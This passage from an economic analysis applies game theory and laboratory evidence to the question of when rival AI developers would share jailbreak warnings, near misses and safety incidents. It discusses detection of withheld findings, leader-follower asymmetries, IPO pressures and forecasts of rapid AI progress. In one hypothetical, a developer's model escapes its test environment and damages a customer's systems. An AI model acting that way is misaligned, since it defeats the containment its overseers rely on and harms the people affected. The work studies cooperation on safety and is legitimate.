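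### When helping a rival raises its prices

Customers' reactions can change the result. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that sell competing products. The firms choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share about their breaches, then set their prices. A firm that shares this information risks a leak that drives customers away. It also helps its rival, because customers have more confidence in a company they know is learning from others.

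In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firm A can gain by sharing information that helps its rival, B, attract customers. When demand for B's product rises, B can charge more, which allows A to raise its own price too. This benefit is larger when customers can easily substitute one product for the other, because the firms then suffer more from price-cutting, so closer rivalry in this sense leads to more sharing. Sharing and security spending also reinforce each other. When B spends more on security, it has more useful information to share, and A responds by sharing and spending more itself. The firms still don't share everything, because the risk of leaks would eventually outweigh the gain.

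The model's second measure of rivalry has the opposite effect on sharing. If customers readily stop buying when a firm raises its price, each firm sells less and gains less from investing in security, so it also shares less.

The optimistic result depends on customers being reassured. If sharing reduces demand for the other firm's product, neither firm shares at all. The result also depends on how the cost of security is modeled. In the main version, a firm pays a lump sum. If the cost instead grows with sales, a useful shared finding lowers B's cost of serving each customer, and B may cut its price. Sharing then becomes less attractive, and if the saving is large enough, each firm shares less when the other shares more.

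For AI developers, testing a new model before release is mostly a fixed cost, while a filter that checks every answer uses computing power each time. The effect of sharing on prices would also be weak between companies that compete mainly on model capability. Where it occurs, customers pay for some of the sharing through higher prices, although Gal-Or and Ghose find that society still gains if the companies do not collude on price.

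| Model | What the rival does with the information | Result | Effect of closer rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein's model, in Ganglmair and Holcomb | Improves it and may return it | Sharing can last if *p*β ≥ θ | Less sharing |
| Gordon and colleagues | Spends less on its own security | Nobody shares voluntarily | Assumed away |
| Gal-Or and Ghose | Reassures its customers and charges more | Partial sharing and more security spending | More sharing, if products become closer substitutes |

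In Stein's model, firms A and B sell identical products to the customers they compete for, so A loses all its profit from those customers when B catches up. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, the products differ, and a stronger B raises its price instead of taking all the business. Developers whose business customers can easily switch models are closer to Stein's case. Players in a laboratory experiment by Ganglmair and colleagues shared less when competition was stronger, which is consistent with Stein's model. But the experiment used Stein's payoffs, so it could not have shown whether helping a rival softens price competition.

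### Trust between AI developers

Askell and colleagues argue that close rivalry between the leading AI companies makes cooperation harder. When two companies are nearly level, each has more to gain by not cooperating when the other does, so each has less reason to expect the other to cooperate.

The first of their five conditions for cooperation (listed in the opening section) is trust that others will cooperate. The other four concern the payoffs and together determine how much trust a company needs before it will share.

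In the single-round table at the start, A did better by withholding, however much it trusted B. Suppose customers punish companies caught withholding, so that when B shares, A can expect only 1 from withholding instead of 3. A then does better by sharing if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to share. If a secrecy agreement also cuts the loss from sharing alone from 1 to 0.5, that threshold falls to about 33 per cent.

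Trust and incentives then reinforce each other. If B knows that A now needs less assurance, B has more reason to expect A to share, and so becomes more willing to share itself. When A sees this, it becomes more confident in B. The reverse can also happen. If A visibly loses confidence in B, B should become less confident in A. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in companies being open about their intentions, and in some forgiveness, which can stop a mistake or misunderstanding from starting a downward spiral.

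Companies may also disagree about how dangerous AI is. A developer that considers the risks small sees little harm in failing to cooperate, and a more cautious rival that knows this will expect nothing in return for cooperating. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis simplifies matters by treating cooperation as all or nothing and assuming that each company understands what the other has done.

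Several formal models of AI developers appeared in the autumn of 2026, but they concern the speed of development and spending on safety, not what companies tell each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow their research to a safe pace without government intervention. In its model, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI has moved ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. A slowdown is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster, the danger is greater, or firms are more patient. Sharing safety findings could speed up safety progress, but it would not be enough by itself, because an outcome in which every firm races can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as AI possibly can.

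*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates how rivals would respond if one company cut its research. In the model's baseline, every company devotes 50 per cent of its resources to research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If one company cuts its research almost to nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only to 35 per cent, and the probability falls to 57 per cent. If a common rule held every company to the same low level, the probability would fall to 6 per cent. If rivals responded just as weakly when one company began sharing incidents on its own, its example would achieve little without an agreement.

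The information security models remain the closest formal guide to sharing between AI developers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some support for applying them to AI, noting that incentives in AI safety can be structured like those in information security. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competition between developers, but leaves for future research when sharing insights that make developers more productive would also make AI safer.

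### Jailbreaks and fixes

Warning a rival about a jailbreak that works on every company's model protects the rival without putting it ahead. Once the finder has fixed its own model, it loses mainly some reputation by sharing the warning, and it may accept that loss in return for similar warnings. Naghizadeh and Liu's repeated game fits this case best. The main danger is the free-riding that Gordon and colleagues describe, since a company that expects warnings may search less hard itself. Stein's model applies only if the rival can improve on the warning and give the finder something useful in return. For instance, the rival might work out why the jailbreak's wording succeeds, and the finder might use that explanation to find other weaknesses.

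Sharing near misses usually depends on repeated dealings too. Customers who never learn of a near miss cannot reward a company for sharing it, so the effect that Gal-Or and Ghose describe is weak unless customers value a company's membership of a sharing group in itself. A detailed account of what went wrong could still start an exchange of the kind Stein describes, if the other company has had a similar lapse and can help find the cause.

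A developer has less reason to share a fix that gives it an advantage over its rivals. Suppose A builds a filter that stops the jailbreak and refuses fewer harmless requests than B's filter does. Customers will notice, so A would lose sales by explaining how its filter works. In Stein's model, A would explain it only if B was likely to respond with an improvement and the two had few customers in common. If the filter also costs less to run, A has another reason to keep it secret, because B could use the saving to cut its prices. A developer could therefore warn its rivals promptly about every jailbreak it finds and still keep its best fixes to itself.

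## Four ways competition breaks the arrangement

Two developers that each gain 10 by hearing a finding and lose 4 by telling one will keep sharing if their discount factor is at least 0.4. This holds only while each notices when the other withholds a finding, the two learn about equally from each other, no finding is far more damaging to admit than the rest, and both expect the rivalry to continue. Competition between AI companies puts all four conditions in doubt.

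### Silence that nobody notices

Suppose that when B keeps a finding to itself, A discovers this with probability *m*, and only then stops sharing. B still saves 4 by withholding, but it now loses the relationship only some of the time. The future relationship is worth δ(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) to B today, so B keeps its promise if

*m* × δ(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *c*, which simplifies to δ ≥ *c*/(*c* + *m*(*b* − *c*)).

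When discovery is certain, this gives 0.4 again. If A discovers half of the incidents B withholds, the lowest workable δ is 0.57. It rises to 0.77 if A discovers one in five, and to 0.93 if A discovers one in twenty. For a red-team finding, one in five may be too high, because the only people who know about the finding work for the company that is hiding it. At that rate, the single round of amends that deterred withholding when A discovered every incident no longer works. B loses 10 in that round, but its expected loss is only 2, which is less than the 4 it gains by withholding.

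A can also suspect B wrongly. Suppose a jailbreak that works on both companies' models appears online, and A concludes that B must have known about it for months, when B may have had no idea. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in a cartel whose members promise to limit their output but cannot see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls both when a member overproduces and when customers buy less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to limiting output.

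In this model no firm ever cheats, and every firm can work this out, but price wars still happen. This is because if firms ignored low prices whenever they believed each other to be honest, each would gain by overproducing. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly price data in which a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway cartel of the 1880s.

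The same logic applies to developers that share findings. Suppose suspicion halts the exchange after 20 per cent of the rounds in which one company withholds, and after 5 per cent of the rounds in which both are honest. If a halt is permanent, sharing now needs a δ of at least 0.85. Companies with a δ of 0.9 could use temporary halts instead, but each would have to last ten rounds to deter withholding. Two honest companies would then spend about a third of their time not sharing. An outsider who saw them stop might wrongly conclude that one had cheated or that the arrangement had failed.

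AI developers are worse off than the cartel in one respect. Green and Porter assume that all the firms see the same price, so they all know when a punishment starts and ends. Developers have no common signal like this. If A privately suspects B and stops sharing incidents, B sees only that A has stopped, and may conclude that A is breaking the promise.

Stock market listings could make it easier to discover that a developer has kept some incidents quiet. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes advises investors to check Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, for disclosure of material AI safety incidents. Such disclosure would raise *m* for a model that escaped and did damage, but would raise it little for a jailbreak or a near miss, which few investors would consider material. Anthropic is also willing to host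 embedded evaluators, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing by a blogger who follows the industry. Evaluators would help here only if rivals learned something from what the evaluators saw.

### A leader and a follower

Now suppose A can see everything B does, but A is ahead. A's findings are still worth 10 to B, but B's are worth only 5 to A, because A's red team has already found most of what B finds. B still needs a δ of 0.4, but A needs 4/5, or 0.8. If B's findings are worth 4 or less to A, A loses at least as much by sharing as it gains from what B shares, so it will never share, however patient it is.

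Even at 5, A gains only 1 a round from the exchange, so small changes can end it. If each developer discovers only one in five of the other's silences, A needs a δ of 0.95. If outside researchers would give A information worth 1 a round that it now gets from B, A has no reason to share.

The companies could agree on uneven terms. Suppose B continues to tell A everything, but A gives a shorter account of each finding. Each short account lowers A's payoff by 2.8 and raises B's by 7. Both can then keep the promise with a δ of about 0.57. But B cannot easily tell whether an account is short by agreement or because A is hiding something.

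A leader that expects to fall behind also has more reason to share. If each company is equally likely to be ahead in any later round, A's expected gain per future round rises from 1 to 3.5, and the δ it needs falls from 0.8 to 0.53.

The lead among AI developers seems to shift quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, to just under $17 billion, but Mowshowitz thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI, noting that people disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Revenue is only a rough guide to which company's red team finds more, but it suggests that neither company can count on staying ahead.

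A small gap can also discourage sharing, because companies that are nearly level have more to lose by helping each other. If closeness meant that a developer lost 6 by telling instead of 4, two equal developers would need a δ of 0.6. Askell and colleagues argue that in a perpetual race, where companies compete to stay ahead and there is no finish line, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. So a company with a long lead has the least to lose by being candid, but it also has the least to learn from its rivals. Sharing is probably easiest between companies that are good at different things or that take turns in the lead.

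### The incident that costs too much to admit

Companies that reliably share routine findings may still hide a serious incident, because admitting it can hurt them far more than anything they have shared before. Suppose the companies are equal again, see everything, and have a δ of 0.7. The future relationship is then worth 0.7 × 6/0.3 = 14 to each of them. A company loses only 4 by sharing an ordinary finding, so both share those reliably. Then one of A's models escapes its test environment and damages a customer's systems, and A would lose 20 by admitting it. A keeps quiet, because the relationship is worth only 14. A would admit the incident only if its δ were at least about 0.77, or about 0.94 if it stood to lose 100.

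Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, found the same pattern in cartels. In their model, firms know how strong demand is before they set prices. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, after which the cartel collapses. The gain from undercutting depends on current demand, while the loss depends on average future demand, so cheating is most tempting in a boom.

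Suppose three firms each earn 10 in a normal year and could earn 30 in a boom, and that a collapse of the cartel would cost each of them 40. A firm that undercuts the others takes their profits. It gains 20 in a normal year, which isn't worth a loss of 40, but it would gain 60 in a boom. The firms can prevent cheating in a boom by cutting their prices until each earns only 20, which lowers the gain from undercutting to 40. These price cuts keep the cartel together, though they look like a price war to an outsider.

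Rotemberg and Saloner cite evidence from cement, cars in the 1950s, and the same railways that Green and Porter discuss. They note that the railways' price wars came when demand was high, whereas in Green and Porter's model unexpectedly low demand sets off a price war. Both explanations could be partly right, and the disagreement shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell why cooperation has faltered.

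Developers could use the cartel's solution and ask for less when more is at stake. A loses 20 by giving a full account of the escape, but it might lose only 10 by giving a bare warning to check a particular weakness in test environments, which would still help B. A promise to tell everything would fail after a serious incident, but the promise can survive at a δ of 0.7 if both companies understand that a bare warning is enough in such cases.

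A also has more reason to admit an incident that is likely to come out anyway. Suppose A loses 20 by admitting the incident, but loses the same 20 plus the relationship, worth 14, if it hides the incident and is exposed. A then does better by admitting it if the chance of exposure is above 59 per cent. If being caught hiding it also led to a loss of 10 in fines or customers, the threshold would fall to 45 per cent. Large incidents have more witnesses than jailbreaks, so the incidents that are most damaging to admit may also be the hardest to hide.

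Very large sums are at stake. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on 19 November 2026 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). At the $1.5 trillion valuation reported by Scripps News in *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), a 1 per cent fall would cost shareholders $15 billion. The shares opened at $111.50, above the offer price of $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

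Rolfes, the analyst in Morningstar, lists how a safety failure could hurt investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and the loss of business customers' trust. Anthropic has more to lose than most because safety is central to its brand. Its S-1 already warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a general warning like that does a company far less damage than a dated account of what one of its models did.

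The cost of admitting an incident probably peaks just before a stock market listing. When Anthropic first filed to go public, analysts thought that listing before OpenAI could be decisive, because investors might not want two such offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. A company in that position has strong reasons to delay bad news for a few months. None of these figures measures *c* directly, because a confidential warning to a rival affects the share price only if it leaks. The cost therefore depends on both the chance of a leak and the company's value.

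### A rivalry that may soon end

The discount factor, δ, includes the chance of another round. Suppose a company values money next round at 0.9 of money today, but sees only a 0.4 chance that the rivalry will continue until then. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is below the 0.4 needed to sustain sharing, so the company stops. It would keep sharing if it put the chance at about 0.44 or more.

Companies might expect the rivalry to end if they believed that AI would soon take over AI research and that the first company to achieve this would leave the others behind. Askell and colleagues considered such an endpoint in 2019 and called the case for it speculative. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic now tells investors that it will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

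Some forecasters expect this soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their largest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

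The effect on sharing depends on how often companies have incidents to report to each other. The table covers the forecast range from mid-November 2026 to the end of 2027, about fourteen months. It assumes that the arrival of such AI would end the rivalry, that the risk is spread evenly over the period, and that companies discount money at 0.9 a year.

| Time between exchanges | δ if the chance of an end is 35% | δ if the chance of an end is 65% |
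|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Three months | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| One year | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Companies that exchange jailbreaks every month would stay far above 0.4 even on the shorter forecast, and above the 0.77 needed when A notices only one silence in five. But a leader that values its rivals' findings at only 5 needs 0.95 under the same conditions, so it would stop sharing on the shorter forecast. Sharing is most at risk for serious incidents that happen about once a year. If the companies had only those to exchange, the shorter forecast alone would end sharing.

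The table probably overstates the danger, because several companies could reach this kind of AI within months of each other and go on competing. Lifland and colleagues also wrote their forecast quickly and acknowledge that it may contain modelling errors. But even a mistaken forecast can end sharing if a company's managers believe it. Such beliefs can also change fast. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expected dates had hardly moved. Less than three months later they brought those dates forward sharply, so a promise to share incidents that made sense in August might no longer have made sense by November.

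A known end date would be worse than an uncertain one, because cooperation would unravel from the last round back to the first. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation until near the end.

Suppose A is purely calculating, but B sees a small chance, *q*, that A plays tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player shares in the first round and then copies whatever B did in the round before. If A ever withholds after B has shared, B will know that A is calculating, and neither will share again. A would gain once and lose the benefits of any later sharing. If A shares, B remains in doubt, and B risks only a small loss by sharing in the hope that A will keep sharing too. So A imitates a tit-for-tat player, and the two share until few rounds remain.

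With the payoffs used here, the proof guarantees that A will behave this way as long as more than 6/*q* + 2 rounds remain. If *q* is 10 per cent, that is 62 rounds. This number does not grow with the length of the game, so in a very long relationship, losing cooperation in the last 62 rounds would hardly matter. But 62 monthly exchanges take more than five years. With only fourteen months left, the guarantee applies only if B thinks A is more likely than not to be a tit-for-tat player. Cooperation may well last longer than the proof guarantees, because the bound is loose. Kreps and colleagues give a case in which the bound allows ten rounds of withholding but only the last round fails.

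Even if B knows that A is calculating, A will still play tit-for-tat if it isn't sure that B knows, and B will pretend to be taken in. In another version of the model, each company suspects that the other may prefer cooperation to cheating. Both can then share until near the end, but only if each expects the other to. If everyone knows that one company would always rather cheat, there is no sharing at all, even if the other company's preference is in doubt.

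This makes a company's reputation for sincerity valuable even if the reputation is false. Askell and colleagues assume in their analysis that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. In the model of Kreps and colleagues, if everyone came to believe that AI developers care about safety only for commercial reasons, that would remove the doubt about each other's motives that keeps developers sharing.

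AI developers do not know which round will be the last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that players can cooperate if they depart even slightly from common knowledge of the number of rounds. Common knowledge means that both know the number, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Two companies with different forecasts are far from having common knowledge, so cooperation is unlikely to unravel completely. The more realistic danger is that they come to expect too few future dealings to make cooperation worthwhile.

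### Reasons to keep talking

An accident at one company may damage public trust in all of them, which gives each a reason to warn the others. Scripps News describes public anxiety that AI threatens lives and livelihoods, so a serious accident would hit an industry that many people already fear. Suppose each warning A gives B is worth 2 to A because it lowers the risk of this shared loss of trust. A's net loss from telling B then falls from 4 to 2.

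| Situation | Lowest δ without a shared loss | Lowest δ with a shared loss worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal companies that see everything | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| One silence in five discovered | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Rival's findings worth only 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both of these problems | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| An incident that costs 20 to admit | 0.77 | 0.69 |

A modest shared loss therefore helps a good deal, especially when the partner's findings are worth little. The last row probably understates the effect, because a warning about a serious incident should prevent more damage than one about an ordinary jailbreak.

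A catastrophe is more likely than a minor failure to hurt both companies, so these figures apply better to warnings about dangerous capabilities than to warnings about everyday jailbreaks. But shared risk also gives both companies a reason to keep an incident from the public once A has told B about it.

Rivals that meet in several markets have more to lose if cooperation breaks down. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when this helps firms cooperate. Contact in a second, identical market makes no difference, because a firm can cheat in both markets at once. If a company gains 10 and loses 4 in each of two exchanges, it gains 20 and loses 8 in total, so the threshold for cooperation stays at 0.4.

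Linking the exchanges in two fields helps only if the fields differ, for example in which company leads. Suppose A is ahead in finding jailbreaks and B is ahead in testing for help with biological weapons. In each field, the leader gains 5 a round from hearing about the other's incidents, the follower gains 10, and each loses 4 by sharing its own. If the companies treat the fields separately, the leader in each needs a δ of at least 0.8 to keep sharing. If they agree that withholding in either field ends both exchanges, each company gains 15 and loses 8 a round, and the threshold falls to 0.53.

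Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that contact across several markets helps sustain cooperation more generally when an extra dollar matters less to a company that is already doing well. Managers' pay, taxes and the difficulty of raising money can all cause this. Losing two relationships at once then hurts a company more than the sum of losing each separately, and cheating in both markets at once brings it less than twice the benefit of cheating in one.

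Dealings outside safety could add to what a company stands to lose. If other cooperation between A and B were worth 3 a round and gave neither a new way to cheat, the relationship would be worth 21 at a δ of 0.7, and A would admit the incident that costs it 20. Some AI developers do have other dealings, such as Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to Anthropic while competing with its models. But contracts govern most of that business, and a supplier that cut off a customer for hiding a jailbreak might face a lawsuit. Linking safety to other dealings also makes mistakes more damaging. If A wrongly suspected B of hiding a jailbreak, it would have to end every exchange between them, including the ones that were working well.

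## Laboratory experiments on repeated dealing

Two patient developers could share everything or nothing, and the theory of repeated games cannot predict which. Economists have studied this choice by paying volunteers, mostly students, to play the prisoner's dilemma in a laboratory. After every round, a computer randomly determines whether the same two people will play another. Both players know the probability of another round, which takes the place of the discount factor, δ. When a game ends, each player starts a new one with a different partner.

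*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. People cooperate more when another round is more likely, but this effect appears mostly after they have had some practice. With payoffs slightly more favourable than those in our example, the pooled data imply that 62 per cent of players cooperate in the first round of their first game when δ is about 0.9, and 49 per cent when it is about 0.1. By the fifteenth game, the figures are 81 and 20 per cent.

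A frontier developer has only a handful of rivals, so it will not have fifteen relationships to practise on. Its managers may bring experience from other industries, but a first agreement to share incidents could still fail even though both companies have good reason to keep it.

### Why a high enough δ is not enough

In treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium, 49 per cent of players cooperated in the opening round of their seventh game, against 14 per cent where it was not. Meeting the equilibrium condition matters, but about half the players who could have gained from lasting cooperation did not try it.

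Two of the treatments had payoffs very close to those in our example, so cooperation was an equilibrium at any δ of about 0.4 or more. An estimated 76 per cent of the 50 players followed a strategy of never cooperating when δ was 0.5, compared with 11 per cent of the 38 players when δ was 0.75.

Doubt about the other player helps to explain the difference. The threshold of 0.4 assumes that A is certain B will share for as long as A does. Suppose instead that A puts the chance of this at *p*, and thinks that B will otherwise always withhold. If A starts by sharing, it can expect 6/(1 − δ) from a willing partner and a single loss of 4 from an unwilling one. If A always withholds, it gets 10 once from a willing partner and nothing from an unwilling one. So A should share if

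*p* × 6/(1 − δ) − (1 − *p*) × 4 ≥ 10*p*, which simplifies to *p* ≥ 2(1 − δ)/(3δ).

| δ | How sure A must be that B is willing to share |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.57 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 29% |
| 0.90 | 7% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette find that when players need to be more than 50 per cent sure of each other, they cooperate about as rarely as in a game with a single round. In our example, that raises the practical threshold from 0.4 to about 0.57. Even above that threshold, cooperation is common only when very little confidence is needed. In three treatments with a δ of 0.875, the confidence needed was about 5, 29 and 35 per cent. In the first, 86 per cent of players opened their seventh game by cooperating, but in the other two about a third did.

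A company's loss from sharing alone therefore matters more than the basic theory suggests. Suppose A would lose 12 instead of 4 if it described a failure and B stayed silent, perhaps because B could use the information to win customers. The theoretical threshold is still 0.4, because in equilibrium neither company ever shares alone. But at a δ of 0.7, A would need to be 55 per cent sure that B would reciprocate, up from 29 per cent. A secrecy agreement that limits this loss could lead a company to try sharing when it otherwise would not.

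Players' experience with one partner also affects how they treat the next. Someone whose last partner opened by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to open by cooperating with a new partner. A developer let down by one rival might become warier of the others.

Players seem to cooperate mostly for practical reasons. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, generosity in other games did not predict who would cooperate. In an experiment by Reuben and Suetens that the survey describes, players could choose one action if the round was the last and another if it was not, and they cooperated less in a last round. People would behave this way if they kept promises to preserve the relationship. However, this is weak evidence about AI developers' motives, because money was the players' only reason to care about the outcome.

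### Choosing and keeping a partner

Unlike developers, players in these games cannot choose their partners. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, let players form their own relationships. In each session, students played seven firms and ten workers for 15 periods. In each period, a firm could offer a wage to one particular worker or to all of them, and ask for an effort level from 1 to 10. More effort increased the firm's earnings but also the worker's costs.

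In the main treatment, workers who accepted the wage could supply as little effort as they liked. In one comparison treatment, the experimenters enforced the agreed effort. In another, they changed everyone's identification number each period so nobody could recognise an earlier partner. The 14 sessions had 238 participants in total.

When nobody enforced the agreement, firms and workers who could recognise each other formed lasting relationships, and firms ended those in which workers made little effort. Average effort was 6.9, compared with 3.3 when partners were anonymous. Enforcement raised average effort to 9.3 and nearly eliminated lasting relationships, because firms no longer cared whom they hired. A reliable contract would therefore be better than a relationship, but it may not be possible to write one that covers undiscovered jailbreaks.

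In a follow-up, *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) ran the same three treatments with ten firms and seven workers, so firms had to compete for partners. The two studies had 493 participants in total.

| Treatment | Average effort, workers plentiful | Average effort, workers scarce | Trades in relationships of six or more periods, workers plentiful | The same, workers scarce |
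|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enforced, partners recognisable | 6.9 | 6.7 | 45% | 23% |
| Not enforced, partners anonymous | 3.3 | 4.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Enforced | 9.3 | 9.6 | 4% | 2% |

When workers were scarce, they accepted 72 per cent of their current firm's offers to continue, compared with 98 per cent when they were plentiful. Most of those who refused took a wage elsewhere that was at least as high. Long relationships were about half as common, although sessions varied so much that the decline could be due to chance. Effort hardly changed. Brown and colleagues attribute this to higher wages, which averaged 54 instead of 40, because many workers respond to a generous wage with effort even when they will never meet the firm again.

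A leading developer whose findings every rival wants is in a similar position to a scarce worker, because it can do without any one partner. But developers that swap findings without payment have no wage to raise, so the drop in long relationships may be a better guide to their behaviour than the steady effort. The experiment also covers only competition for partners. It omits the risk that a developer helps a competitor by sharing a finding, because a worker's extra effort did not help a competitor.

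Everyone in these markets knew that period 15 would be the last, but average effort still rose until about period 11. It then fell sharply, much as Kreps and colleagues' model of doubt about motives would suggest. When workers were scarce, effort began to fall earlier and fell more steeply.

In the laboratory too, players' behaviour depends on what they can get by leaving a relationship. In an experiment by Wilson and Wu that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, players left much more often once leaving paid more than they could guarantee themselves by staying. In another, by Honhon and Hyndman, players cooperated less when they could leave and find someone new, but an objective record of past behaviour that followed them from game to game restored cooperation.

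### When a breach may be a mistake

In the treatments so far, players saw exactly what their partners had chosen. For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber recruited 384 participants at Harvard and set δ at 0.875. In most treatments, the computer reversed one choice in eight, so a player who saw the partner defect could not tell whether the partner had meant to.

The treatments differed in how much the other player gained for each unit a player gave up by cooperating. Players cooperated in 32 per cent of rounds at a ratio of 1.5, where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and in 49, 61 and 59 per cent at ratios of 2, 2.5 and 4. At 2.5, the ratio in our example, players still defected in more than a third of rounds, even though δ was far above the basic threshold.

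With the ratio at 4, Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate.

| | No errors | One choice in 16 | One choice in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 48 | 58 | 90 |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after a partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

Occasional errors did little harm because players made allowances for them. Many waited for two or three defections before responding, and some told the experimenters they had assumed the first was an accident. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, these patient strategies were among the most profitable. Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the experiment in 2016, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

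A developer that first hears of a rival's incident from the press might therefore do well to ask about it before ending the exchange. But Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that a player who alternates between cooperating and defecting can take advantage of one who punishes only two defections in a row. A company could exploit a patient rival in the same way by withholding every second finding.

These players at least knew that they had both seen the same result, whereas developers usually have only private suspicions. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) compared three conditions with the same expected payoffs. In one, each player saw the other's true choice. In the other two, each saw a report that was wrong one time in ten. Under public monitoring both players saw both reports, while under private monitoring each saw only the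 report about the other.

According to Dal Bó and Fréchette, the probability of continuing to another round (δ) was 0.9, and 134 people took part in the accurate and public monitoring conditions. In the last four games, 65 per cent of players opened by cooperating under accurate monitoring, where they saw true choices, compared with 73 per cent under public monitoring and 61 per cent under private monitoring. Players under private monitoring were as slow to punish as those under public monitoring, but less willing to forgive once they had started punishing. This is understandable, since a player under private monitoring may not know what the other is punishing.

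Cooperation can therefore survive private suspicion, as long as the suspicions are usually right. In another experiment covered by the survey, Matsushima and Toyama gave players private reports that were correct either 90 or 60 per cent of the time. With a δ of 0.967, which made another round almost certain, 78 per cent of players opened by cooperating when the reports were 90 per cent accurate, but only 44 per cent did when they were 60 per cent accurate. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that about 43 per cent would have cooperated with the same payoffs in a single round, so the less accurate reports apparently removed the whole benefit of meeting again.

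Players in these two experiments received a report after every round, whereas a developer may learn nothing for months and then obtain firm proof that a rival hid a finding. Rare but reliable evidence might deter a rival better than constant but unreliable evidence, but neither experiment tested this.

Explaining a bad result afterwards may also help. In an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder with only 16 participants, the computer sometimes gave both players a bad payoff whatever they had chosen. Players cooperated in 68 per cent of their choices when the experimenters revealed these interventions afterwards, and in 21 per cent when they did not. If the same is true of companies, a developer with an innocent reason for its silence would gain by offering proof of it.

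### Groups and names

A group such as the Frontier Model Forum can punish a member for withholding incidents only if the other members know which company it is. Duffy and Ochs had groups of six and 14 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a 90% chance of another round after each one. Players were matched with a new anonymous partner every round and knew only what their own partners had done. After players gained a little experience, cooperation fell to about the level of a single-round game in groups of both sizes, while fixed pairs cooperated much more.

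Camera and Casari tested groups of four with a continuation probability (δ) of 0.95. Some players saw everyone's actions without names, and others saw the names too. By the fifth game, players who saw names cooperated significantly more. In the second round, 89 per cent of them cooperated with a new partner who had cooperated with somebody else, compared with 62 per cent when that partner had defected against somebody else. Only 40 per cent cooperated with a partner who had defected against them.

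Removing company names from incident reports makes sharing less risky, but this evidence suggests it also makes silent members harder to punish. An incident-sharing body could instead reveal names only to members, or publish only how much each company contributes. The second option would tempt companies to submit trivial findings. In these experiments, the computer recorded every defection, whereas an incident-sharing body depends on its members to report. Dal Bó and Fréchette leave open who would volunteer such reports and how other players would use them.

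### From students to companies

Participants at Harvard earned $22 on average for a session of about 90 minutes and typically took 1.3 seconds to decide. A developer deciding whether to admit that a model escaped has lawyers, days to think, and shareholders who could lose billions. More thought might bring companies' behavior closer to what the theory predicts. In one experiment with a high δ, groups with higher scores on an intelligence test learned to cooperate and other groups did not. But lawyers are paid to worry about the worst case, which in these games is being the only one to cooperate. Students may also be unusually trusting. When Bigoni and colleagues ran a game like Camera and Casari's with university staff, the staff cooperated less than students had, but still more than people do when they play only one round.

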